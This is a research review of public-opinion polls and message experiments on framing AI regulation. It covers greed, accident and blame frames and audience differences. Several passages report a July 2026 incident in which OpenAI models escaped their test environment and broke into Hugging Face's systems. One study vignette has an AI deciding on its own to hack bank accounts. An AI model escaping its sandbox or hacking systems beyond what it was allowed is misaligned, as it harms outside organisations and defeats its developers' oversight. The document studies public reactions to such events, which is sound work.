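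The rise at "robbery" is weak evidence that moral condemnation is especially persuasive, because readings rose about as steeply in response to a practical remedy. When the message about an independent regulator reached its proposal for a body with legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems, readings rose by 11 to 18 points in 12 seconds, depending on the type of listener. Some of the rise at "robbery" may also be a delayed reaction to the earlier explanation of what the companies did.

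The message about workers made a more direct accusation of greed, saying that global corporations wanted to replace British workers with AI, "pocket the profits, and send them overseas". This time the dial readings fell among two groups with little interest in AI, to 47.5 in one and 48.9 in the other, just below the neutral point of 50. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights interpret the fall as a success because they think people disapproved of what the companies might do, not of the message.

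That may be right, since both groups' readings recovered once the message turned to a solution. But if a rise after "robbery" and a fall after "pocket the profits" are both treated as successes, no result could count against accusing companies. A listener who hears about something bad may turn the dial down to rate the thing itself, even when asked to rate how persuasive the message is. Dial readings are therefore easiest to interpret when a message describes something the listener wants.

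First impressions also differed from considered ratings. The message about innovation and growth had the highest readings after ten seconds but the lowest considered rating overall. A message about long-term human control of AI had the lowest readings at the start and end of the recording, yet many people rated it higher once they had thought about it. Its considered rating was 77 among "Alarmed Populists", the report's name for the fifth of the public who worry most about AI and trust the government least.

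The copyright message had the highest considered rating (75.4), followed by the messages on the regulator (72.7), workers (72.2), and innovation and growth (67.1). It also did best with the most worried listeners, scoring 84 among Alarmed Populists and 83 among "Pragmatic Sceptics", who use AI heavily and want it governed. The workers message scored 79.4 among Alarmed Populists but 69.6 among "Hopeful Regulators", who are more optimistic about AI. In focus groups, several professionals agreed with its case for protecting workers but disliked its patriotic opening.

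Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights conclude that the best predictor of a message's success is whether it names specific actors, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. They recommend casting "a handful of US tech billionaires" as the villain. Five messages on five different subjects can't support such a general rule. The copyright message may have won because people already felt strongly about copyright, as the report partly acknowledges, and the main actor in the second-place message was a regulator, not a wrongdoer. The gap between first and last place was only about eight points on a 100-point scale.

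### Company leaders as messengers

Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the heads of AI companies, and these might seem especially credible because they run against the speakers' commercial interests. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that this argument works better with liberals than with conservatives.

Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with dials, in July and August 2026. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. They heard a script in favour of AI safety rules. It began with current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then covered catastrophic risks and then regulation. They also heard an optimistic script from the other side and did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy.

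In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

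The incident is a likely explanation for the change, but two rounds of small groups can't establish it. Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a more popular one, that AI is dehumanising, and added an admission to the script that the risks sounded like science fiction. News about AI continued between the rounds. Engagious did not report dial scores, group sizes or the client's name.

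Greater concern about catastrophe may not have increased support for regulation either. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. None would directly slow or pause AI development, so a participant could agree with the whole script without wanting a slowdown.

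Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

The incident story is closer to the technical-accident frame than to the greed frame, because it is mainly about an AI system behaving in a way its makers did not intend. But the script also said that regulation was necessary because the leading companies were not taking safety seriously, which is an accusation of negligence. The test doesn't show whether listeners responded to the accident, the accusation or both. It does suggest that a concrete event can persuade people in a way that a famous person's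 prediction cannot.

This seems hard to reconcile with the British advice never to present AI itself as the actor. The two tests may differ because the British survey took place months before the incident became public, when there was less real evidence to support a warning about loss of control. In British focus groups, people dismissed the idea of losing control of AI, and one said that you could just "pull the plug out".

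Executives may also be poor messengers because people already have opinions about them. In the British survey, 44% of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, viewed Musk favourably, compared with 3% of Green supporters. Far more people viewed AI companies unfavourably than favourably, and the gap was wider when the question called them American. Independent regulators were the most popular institution listed. In the focus groups, no one could name an individual they trusted on AI.

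Most Americans also distrust reassurances about AI and jobs, according to *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a presentation by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research. In a March 2026 survey it reports, 26% trusted "leaders in government and the technology industry" when they said that AI would not cause widespread job losses, while 67% did not. The question combined politicians with executives, so it can't show which group people distrusted. Distrust of these reassurances also doesn't mean that people believe the same leaders' warnings.

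This creates a difficulty for speakers who use the greed frame. If they say that AI executives care only about money and then quote the same executives on the danger of AI, listeners may suspect that the warning is also a sales pitch. The two messages don't contradict each other, since a greedy person can make an honest admission.

### Agreement with accusations of greed

Pollsters have also measured how many people agree with moral criticism of AI when they don't know who is speaking. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned to keep states free to regulate AI. They showed participants five real, unattributed quotations in random order. The table gives agreement among voters nationally.

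| Speaker | Main claim | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" and develop systems that reflect justice | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI is against the working man and is "operating to install a rich and powerful elite" | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | The United States should cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
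| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, and developing it is "a moral obligation" | 32% |

Hawley's statement is the closest to the greed frame, although he blames AI itself rather than the companies. It did better than all three statements in favour of AI, but fewer than half of voters agreed with it. The Pope's statement was more popular and is also moral, but he tells developers to behave well without accusing them of behaving badly. It is also much easier to agree with, because few people would say that AI developers should ignore justice, and agreeing doesn't commit anyone to a policy.

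Andreessen's statement shows that moral language doesn't always help. He presented faster AI development as a duty to our children, and 31% of voters disagreed, almost as many as agreed. Only 18% disagreed with Altman's more practical claim about scientific progress. The statements differed in many other ways, but companies may do worse by arguing for AI on moral grounds than by talking about its uses.

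These figures show agreement, not persuasion, because Toscano and Stone did not measure whether any quotation changed support for regulation.

The same caution applies to the British report's claim that attacking billionaires unites left and right. Respondents chose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers "to drive growth". Overall, 63.5% chose to rein in billionaires and 27.1% to support business, but the results varied widely by party.

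| Voting intention | Rein in billionaires | Support business |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% |
| Conservative | 47% | 49% |

Majorities of both Green and Reform supporters chose the option about billionaires. But the question measured opinions about billionaires and business, not whether criticizing billionaires makes people want AI regulated. In the same survey, 78% supported giving the government power to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems. Campaigners can therefore find a larger majority without mentioning billionaires, though the two questions offered different alternatives, so the gap doesn't prove that leaving billionaires out makes an appeal stronger.

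Blue Rose Research found similar views in the United States. In March 2026, 55% of Americans said that technology companies should not be able to make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates. Another 24% said the companies should be able to profit as much as the market allows. Support for the first option was 64% among Kamala Harris voters, 55% among swing voters and 46% among Trump voters, 30% of whom chose the second. Many Americans, including many Republicans, are therefore already sympathetic to the greed frame. But the remedy they chose was to make companies pay for lost jobs, which companies could do without slowing AI development.

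### Tests with random assignment

A few of these organisations have used random assignment. The British survey gave each person one of three versions of a question about regulating AI: a neutral one, one about dependence on the United States, and one about competition with China. According to the report, the version about the United States raised support by 10 points and the one about China raised it by 2.

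With about 900 people per version, a difference of more than roughly five points is unlikely to be due to chance, so the effect of mentioning American dependence is probably real. The result suggests that pointing to a powerful outsider can increase support for regulation. But dependence on another country is different from corporate greed, and the argument would make little sense to an American audience.

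Toscano and Stone randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI. Both Trump voters and Harris voters were more inclined to support candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children, which is evidence that the policy could win votes. The experiment did not vary the reason a candidate gave for the policy, so it can't show whether calling the companies greedy would win more votes.

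Blue Rose Research tested more than 1,000 political videos in survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026, including some that accuse corporations of greed. It found that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One example warns that "mega-corporations" will "fire everyone, keep all the profits, and leave you with nothing".

This is a strong version of the greed frame, but much of the video's appeal could come from its promises of free health care, a new job for anyone who loses theirs to AI, and protection of their income up to $250,000. The test also measured support for a political party, and the video proposes taxing the companies that profit from AI rather than slowing them down. A fully convinced viewer might want AI to keep growing so that there is more to tax.

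The best-designed tests of the greed frame come from FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). FrameWorks is a nonprofit that advises campaigners on language, and it wants AI that serves the public interest and doesn't harm disadvantaged communities. Between July 2022 and March 2023, it ran three online experiments with 7,867 American adults in total. In each, a control group read nothing and everyone else read one short message for at least 30 seconds.

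Several of the messages accused companies of greed. One in the second experiment said that "private interests and profits are put above the public's best interests" and that companies could use "irresponsible programming practices" without being held accountable. One in the third said that big corporations could create AI that increased their profits "while ignoring the harms it can cause in society", and that the system was "rigged to put profits over people".

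The second experiment included a fairly clean test of the accusation. FrameWorks wrote two hopeful messages about a future in which AI benefits everyone. For each message, one group read it on its own and another read it after a paragraph criticising companies for putting profit first. Comparing the groups would show the effect of adding the criticism, though the extra paragraph also made the message longer.

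FrameWorks published results only for the messages behind its recommendations, so there are none for this comparison or for either message quoted above. One message it does recommend, an appeal to justice from the second experiment, also included the accusation that private interests and profits come before the public's interests. According to FrameWorks, this message helped people see that biased AI harms disadvantaged communities. But FrameWorks gave no figures and did not say whether the message changed support for any policy. The accusation was only one sentence in a longer appeal to treat everyone fairly, so it may not have caused the effect.

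The closest result with published figures comes from a test of two versions of a metaphor. One group read that AI "echoes" society's biases. Another read nearly the same text, but with the claim that the powerful have most of the control and that AI echoes their interests. Compared with the control group, the first version raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75%, which was not statistically significant, and the second raised it by 6.5%, which was.

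This suggests that mentioning power can make harm more believable. But FrameWorks compared each version only with the control group, so it's unclear whether the difference between the versions could be due to chance. The third experiment tested 14 messages on at least five sets of questions, making at least 70 comparisons with the control group. Even if no message had any effect, about three or four of every 70 comparisons would look statistically significant. The text about power also described the harm as unintentional, so it was a weak accusation.

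FrameWorks Institute nevertheless recommends telling people that "a handful of powerful companies" control AI. It bases this advice mainly on August 2024 interviews with 50 people, who were more likely to suggest solutions such as regulating the industry after reading such messages than before. The interviews had no control group, and a conversation about corporate power may itself lead people to mention regulation.

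Its other advice could work against a campaign that cites catastrophic risk as the reason to slow AI. FrameWorks recommends explaining that AI finds patterns in data and isn't conscious, partly because this calmed people who feared that AI would take over. FrameWorks welcomes that effect because it wants people to concentrate on bias and injustice, but a campaigner who thinks loss of control is a real danger would see it as a drawback.

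The missing results matter because FrameWorks asked about a policy close to a pause. Its first survey included a question about halting the use and development of AI at existing companies until an independent assessment had dealt with all concerns. That question isn't on FrameWorks' list of those it changed for the second experiment, so people who read the accusations about profit apparently answered it too. FrameWorks may therefore already have data on whether an accusation of greed makes Americans more willing to halt AI, although with about 225 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a Cohen's d of about 0.26 or more.

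## Who people blame when an AI system causes harm

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, pointed out that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

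Speakers can frame this story as one of greed or as a technical accident. The Engagious dial tests mixed the two frames, so they can't show which works better. Research on blame helps a little, because it shows whom people hold responsible when a speaker hasn't accused anyone.

In August 2026, YouGov asked the British public who bears the most responsibility when AI systems gain unauthorised access to the internet and to other organisations' computers during internal testing. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system. Another 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI entered, while 14% did not know. The share blaming the company that built the system hardly varied with age.

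When asked how to prevent such incidents, 64% of respondents wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes, and 61% wanted stricter government regulation of testing. Fewer supported independent audits before release (42%) or voluntary codes and self-regulation (24%). Stricter testing rules might delay some releases, but YouGov did not report a question about slowing AI development itself.

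### When listeners supply the culprit

YouGov described these incidents without mentioning greed or haste, yet most people blamed the company. If people who hear a technical-accident message also blame the company, the greed frame would have less additional effect.

Suppose that 56% of people who hear the technical-accident message blame the company anyway, and that blaming the company makes a person 10 percentage points more likely to support slowing AI (the 10 points are invented for illustration). If a greed message led all of the other 44% to blame the company too, support would be 4.4 points higher than with the technical-accident message. If it persuaded a quarter of them, support would be 1.1 points higher. With support starting at about 64%, an experiment would need roughly 30,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 1.1-point difference.

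The 56% is probably too high for this purpose, because YouGov asked people to name someone. The published answers add up to 99%, so if there was an option such as "no one", almost nobody chose it. A person who hears about a software fault on the radio may never ask who was to blame. News coverage may also have suggested a culprit before the poll. Booth's article, for example, reported that experts thought the incident had exposed major gaps in safety and monitoring.

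People can also hold a company responsible without thinking it greedy. Most people would expect a dog's owner to pay for a bite even if the owner had been careful, and the 64% who want companies to be liable may be applying the same rule. A greed message could still make these people angrier or make them want a harsher remedy, but the calculation above doesn't include either effect.

The Path Model of Blame, a psychological theory developed by Malle and colleagues, helps explain why people might blame a company for an accident. According to the model, people first judge whether someone caused the harm and whether they meant to. If the harm was unintentional, blame depends on whether that person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that these factors reliably predicted how people ranked the fault of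 the victim, the user and the company in cases of harm involving AI.

The technical-accident frame presents the harm as unintentional, but listeners still have to judge whether the company could have prevented it. The claim that complex systems fail unpredictably could seem to excuse the company, or it could lead listeners to conclude that the company shouldn't have built a system it couldn't predict, which is close to the hubris frame. Listeners may also judge companies more strictly than people. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

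### Blaming the AI, the user or the victim

YouGov's published results don't include the AI itself among the possible culprits. When researchers offer that option, many people take it.

Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online studies with British and American participants for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In the first study, 50 people read about a man who asked an AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decided by itself to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the man's at 45. The story did not mention the company that made the system.

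A later study added a developer who had failed to test the system properly. The developer received the most blame (82), ahead of the AI (68) and the user (36). People blamed the user 13 points less than did a group that read about the same request without a developer, even though the version with the developer also said that the user had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. Blame for the AI fell by only five points, which could easily be due to chance. Mentioning a careless developer therefore seems to reduce blame for the user more than blame for the AI.

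People do, however, blame an AI less than a human for the same decision. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI made the vague request and a man decided to hack the accounts, participants gave the man a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision.

People who blame an AI system for harm don't necessarily blame the company that deployed it. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, which included a voice-cloning scam and a data loss. Participants first learned what legally counts as fault, then divided the fault in each case among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of the participants, 36% assigned some fault to the AI.

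Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The range is too wide to give a good estimate of how common the shift is, but the result shows that people don't automatically pass the AI's share to the company.

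These cases gave jurors good reasons to blame other people. In the voice-cloning case, the victims had posted videos that made the cloning possible and then failed to check whether the call was real. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI both developed and used the models, and only 7% of Britons held the hacked company mainly responsible for such break-ins. The public may therefore see more people to blame besides the AI company when harm comes from misuse, such as scams, than when a company loses control of its own system.

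In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, human-like language in articles about AI did not noticeably change how people ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for everyday mishaps. That weakens one possible reason for the British campaign advice never to present AI as the actor, which is that saying "the AI broke in" might lead people to blame the company less. But the articles explained how AI works and did not describe an incident, so describing a break-in as the AI's own decision could still affect whom people blame.

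### From blame to anger to regulation

Blame matters to a campaign only if it changes what people want done. *Attributional Ambiguity in AI-Mediated Harm* (2026), a study from Hong Kong Baptist University, proposes how it could. The study surveyed 705 people online about harm that occurs when companies rely on AI, such as discrimination.

The researchers started from attribution theory, which concerns how people explain events and the effects of those explanations. They measured whether people thought the company had acted intentionally, was accountable, and had caused the harm through its own negligence. In their model, these perceptions affect how much anger and empathy people feel, and those emotions predict whether people forgive the company and whether they demand regulation of AI. These outcomes are separate, so someone can forgive a company and still want the government to step in.

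This model links perceived intent to anger, and anger to demand for regulation. A greed frame, which says that a company knowingly took a risk for money, should therefore increase demand for regulation by making the harm seem more intentional. But the model also includes negligence, and an accident can look negligent even if no one was greedy.

A survey like this can show that people's answers fit the proposed chain, but not that the chain runs in that direction. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between blame and anger, and 0.4 between anger and demand for regulation (these figures are also invented). If blame affects demand for regulation only through anger, the correlation between blame and demand should be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

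The chain could also run in reverse. People who already want AI regulated may get angry when a company's AI does harm, and their anger may lead them to blame the company. The predicted correlation is again 0.2, as it is if anger comes first and causes both blame and support for regulation. All three accounts fit the same answers equally well, but only the first, in which blame leads to anger and anger to support, implies that a message about blame would increase support for regulation.

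Random assignment could show whether anger adds to opposition or only accompanies it. In the experiments on hiring algorithms, moral messages made people angrier than practical ones did but no more opposed, which suggests that anger may sometimes accompany opposition without adding to it.

### One failure described in two ways

In a direct test, researchers would describe the same AI failure as negligence to one group and as a malfunction to another, then ask both groups about regulating or slowing AI. The closest experiments measured blame or plans to boycott a company instead.

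Wu's (2025) master's thesis at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, *Examining AI Crisis Strategies and Communication Effectiveness Through Situational Crisis Communication Theory*, gave 402 participants different explanations of the same crash, which was based on the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car. Participants read a news report that treated the crash as either an ethical or a technical problem, and a company response that also treated it as one or the other.

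Neither the report's explanation nor the company's had a significant effect on how responsible people thought the company was. Wu suggests that responsibility for AI failures is hard to judge from a short text and that people distrust both the media and companies. People may also have decided that the company was responsible as soon as they read about the death, so that neither explanation changed their minds much. The results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

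Comparing two halves of a sample of 402 gives a margin of error of about 0.2 on Cohen's d, so the ethical version could have made people blame the company slightly more without the experiment detecting it. Calling a crash an ethical problem is also milder than saying that a company put profit ahead of safety. Participants who saw more harm felt more anger and moral outrage, and angrier participants were more willing to boycott the company. These links have the same weakness as those in the Hong Kong survey.

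Carro and Lagnado's study that added a developer came closer to the greed frame. One group of participants read that the developer knew the AI could suggest ways to attack banks but released it to get to market quickly and beat competitors. The other group read that the developer had not done enough safety testing. The table gives average ratings from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Knew the danger, released it to beat competitors | Did not do enough testing |
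|---|---|---|
| Developer's blame | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Developer's role in causing the harm | 77.9 | 81.8 |
| How far the developer could foresee the harm | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| User's blame | 87.5 | 36.4 |

People thought the first developer was much better able to foresee the harm, but they didn't blame it more. They blamed it 4.5 points less, which is within the margin of error of about eight points. At face value, acting out of greed despite a known danger drew no more blame than carelessness.

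But the user in the first story told the AI to hack the bank, while the user in the second only asked it for money. A criminal user may draw attention away from a greedy company, so the comparison could hide a real effect of greed. Both developers had also done something wrong, so the study compares greed with carelessness. A malfunction at a careful company might have produced much less blame.

In a third experiment, described by Nguyen and colleagues, participants read short accounts based on real AI failures. When an account described a moral violation, they judged the AI's conduct more wrong, but not the conduct of the organisation, the programmers or the users. A message can therefore make an event seem more immoral without directing blame at the people the speaker has in mind. Messages about greed may avoid this problem because they name the company.

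### Distrust of companies' motives

Many people suspect AI companies of acting for their own benefit even without hearing about a particular failure. In June 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 43% thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% were not sure.

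Among people with an opinion, nearly two-thirds saw the proposals as mainly self-serving. A message about greed would repeat what they already believe. The third of respondents who were unsure are a more promising audience, though many may not follow the subject.

Suspicion of companies can also reduce support for regulation. Someone who believes that AI companies act only for profit may conclude that their leaders' calls for a slowdown are a trick to keep smaller rivals out. A speaker who uses the greed frame would have to explain why a policy those companies support is still a good idea.

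Distrust of companies' motives can also lead people to support remedies unrelated to the pace of AI development. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports 69% support for making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund.

A survey of 1,099 American adults in mid-2023 links distrust more directly to support for slowing AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) combined three questions into a measure of trust in the AI industry. One was about trust in companies generally, and another was about whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits. The third was about whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions, which is closer to hubris than to greed.

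Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted the industry more were less supportive of slowing AI. After they adjusted for demographics and other kinds of trust, support was 0.27 standard deviations lower for each additional standard deviation of trust in the industry. The difference fell to 0.14 when they also adjusted for how dangerous people thought AI was, which was much more strongly linked to support for slowing AI (0.49). Trust in the industry was less closely linked to support for banning advanced AI, and that link disappeared after the same adjustment.

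If these links were causal, a greed message that lowered trust by half a standard deviation would raise support for slowing AI by 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations. A message that raised perceived danger by the same amount would raise support by about 0.25 standard deviations. By this estimate, convincing people that AI is dangerous would raise support more than convincing them that its makers are greedy. An accusation of greed might both lower trust and raise perceived danger, since people may think a greedy company's products are more dangerous.

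A larger and more recent survey found no clear link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, Britain, China and India, in December 2025. However, people who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly that it requires regulation.

The studies may disagree because they measured different outcomes. A person who trusts AI companies can still think that AI needs rules, as it does in medicine or aviation, but has less reason to want the companies to slow down. The surveys also covered different countries and years. Lundgren and Tallberg's participants slightly preferred government authority to self-regulation by firms. When they chose between pairs of invented proposals, the difference was about three percentage points, compared with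 12 for putting safety ahead of innovation.

How well the greed frame works also depends on what people think of government, which would have to enforce a slowdown. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters. Asked which was the greater threat to the country's future, 52% chose big technology companies and 47% big government. In 2019, 35% had chosen the companies and 58% the government. The change suggests that more Americans are now open to criticism of technology companies. But the question concerned the whole technology industry, and nearly half of voters still saw the government as the greater threat.

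In the survey by Bullock and colleagues, people who had more trust in government to regulate AI were more supportive of slowing it. After accounting for perceived danger, this link (0.16) was about as strong as the link between distrust of the AI industry and support for slowing AI (0.14). A message that greedy companies have bought the politicians could reduce trust in both companies and government, and the lower trust in government might cancel the support gained from distrust of companies.

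## Which audiences respond to which arguments

Support for slowing AI varies with trust, perceived danger, party, religion, age and gender. Campaigners use these differences to choose their audiences, often by polling to find which groups already agree with them. But these polls don't measure whose minds a message would change.

### Support and persuadability

Suppose researchers randomly assign teachers and engineers to read a message about AI or no message, then ask them whether AI development should slow down.

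| Group | Support without the message | Support with the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Engineers | 50% | 58% | +8 points |

Teachers are still far more supportive of slowing AI than engineers after both groups read the message. A poll of people who had read it would make it look most effective on teachers, even though it had no net effect on them. Teachers might still be the best people to ask for signatures, because they already agree.

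The ceiling problem can also make a message seem to work better with one group than another. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. If a message persuaded one in ten of the people in each party who did not already agree, support would rise by 2.4 points among Democrats and 4.6 points among Republicans. The message would look almost twice as effective with Republicans, although it persuaded the same share of those who could be persuaded in both parties.

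### Why subgroup effects need large samples

An experiment needs about 785 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of d = 0.2. To test whether the message affects liberals and conservatives differently, researchers estimate its effect in each group and subtract one from the other. If the sample is split evenly between the groups, each effect is estimated from half as many people, which doubles its variance (the square of its standard error). The variance of the difference is the sum of the two groups' variances, so it is four times the variance of the average effect.

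The experiment would therefore need four times as many people, or about 3,140, to detect a difference of 0.2 between the groups. A difference of 0.1 is more realistic and would take about 12,600 people to detect.

The subgroup sizes in a real poll show the same problem. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans, including people who lean towards each party, with margins of error of 4.3 and 4.7 points. The last three rows of the table give the margins that would apply if a random half of the respondents had read a message first.

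| Quantity | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Share of Republicans who give an answer | ±4.7 points |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | ±6.4 points |
| Effect of the message on all adults | ±5.8 points |
| Effect of the message on Republicans | ±9.4 points |
| Difference between its effects on the two parties | ±12.7 points |

The 22-point gap between the parties on the pace of AI is far too large to be due to chance. But a message would have to move one party about 13 points more than the other for this poll to detect the difference, and few messages about AI have moved any group that much.

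Researchers who test ten separate subgroups have about a 40% chance of finding at least one that appears to respond unusually, even if the message affects everybody equally, which is a reason for caution about the subgroup results of the MaxDiff and dial tests.

### Age, gender, income and familiarity with AI

Researchers know much more about which groups support slowing AI than about which groups change their views in response to a message. The table shows how support varied with personal characteristics in the 2023 survey by Bullock and colleagues. Each figure is the difference in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the characteristic, adjusted for race and the other characteristics. Asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant.

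| Characteristic | Support for slowing AI | Support for banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Older | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Female | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Higher income | +0.03* | +0.07 |
| More education | +0.03* | 0.00* |
| More conservative | +0.02* | +0.11 |
| More exposure to AI | −0.16 | −0.06* |

These differences are small. The figure for gender implies that women were about 0.4 points more supportive of slowing AI than men on a seven-point scale. These characteristics and race together explained 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% for bans. Adding the measures of trust raised these shares to 28% and 20%, and adding perceived danger raised both to 46%.

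A campaigner would learn more by asking people how dangerous they think AI is than by asking their age, sex, income and politics. But thinking AI is dangerous is close to wanting it slowed, and someone who already wants it slowed may call it dangerous to justify that view.

People who had used or heard more about AI were less supportive of slowing it, but this link disappeared once Bullock and colleagues adjusted for trust. Using AI may make people trust it, or people who trust it may use it more. The public as a whole has become more worried as AI use has spread. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew data in SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI*.

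The age pattern may have reversed since 2023. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that people under 30 expressed more concern in the AP-NORC poll than people aged 60 or older. Worry about jobs is one possible reason. In a 2026 Harris poll reported by Axios, 42% of Generation Z expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 37% of baby boomers and 33% of millennials. People can worry about their jobs without wanting AI slowed, so the polls don't show that young people now support a slowdown more, but they do make it risky to choose an audience based on the 2023 figures.

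Pew Research Center found in its 2025 survey that Americans across demographic groups were much more likely to be concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

### Conservatives' distrust of AI

In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, Castelo and Ward (2021) ran five online studies to explain why conservatives trusted AI less than liberals did. They proposed that conservatives are more sensitive to risk in general and so see more of it in AI.

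In the first study, 400 people read about AI's abilities and about the worry that it could take jobs or turn against humans. More socially conservative people were less comfortable with AI that diagnoses diseases (a standardised coefficient of −0.13) or drives cars (−0.19). They also saw more risk in these uses, which statistically accounted for most of the difference in comfort. As Castelo and Ward acknowledge, these are correlations, so they don't show that conservatism makes people see more risk or that seeing risk causes the discomfort.

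If risk is the explanation, conservatives should not object to AI more than other people do when little is at stake. In the second study, 417 people rated how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from judging jokes to diagnosing diseases. Conservatives trusted it less only with the more consequential tasks, and the coefficient was only −0.04. In the third study, of 502 people, conservatives saw more risk in an AI that drives a car (0.27) but not in one that recommends music (0.04).

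By this reasoning, conservatives should especially want to restrict advanced AI, since a mistake with it could be far worse than a car crash. The 2023 survey partly supports this. Conservatives were more supportive of bans, and most of that difference disappeared after adjusting for perceived danger. But they were no more supportive of slowing AI, perhaps because two of the three statements about slowing AI mentioned "government regulation" and none of the statements about bans did. In dial tests, too, conservatives accepted specific safety measures more readily than "more regulation".

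### The partisan shift

Party differences have changed since these studies. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, a Pew text that a blog reposted in May 2026, reports that Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. In the latest survey, apparently from June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. National concern rose over the same period, so Democrats must have caught up by becoming more worried.

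By 2026, Democrats were more sceptical of AI than Republicans on several measures. Axios reported that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the previous year, compared with 35% of Democrats. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap was one point for Anthropic, which had clashed with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models.

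Castelo and Ward warned that conservatives might dislike AI companies, which they described as relatively liberal, rather than AI itself. The later shift fits that explanation, since several technology companies have become more popular with Republicans. A simpler explanation, that Republicans are following a president who promotes AI, also fits. The polls can't distinguish between the two, but both imply that attitudes to AI depend partly on current politics and could change again.

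Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. Republicans put more weight on competing with China, and Democrats on limiting environmental harm. Neither party has a clear advantage, as 23% of adults trust the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither.

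### Religious belief

Most recent surveys of religious Americans cover AI's effect on faith rather than how fast AI should develop. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 churchgoers concerned about AI's impact on Christianity* describes a September 2025 Lifeway Research survey of 1,200 Protestant churchgoers. Concern was higher among those with evangelical beliefs (67%) than among the others (55%).

Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God* reports that these Christians still use AI. They worry that AI will take God's place in people's lives, whereas the playing-God frame is an accusation against the people who build AI. Agreeing with one therefore doesn't imply agreeing with the other.

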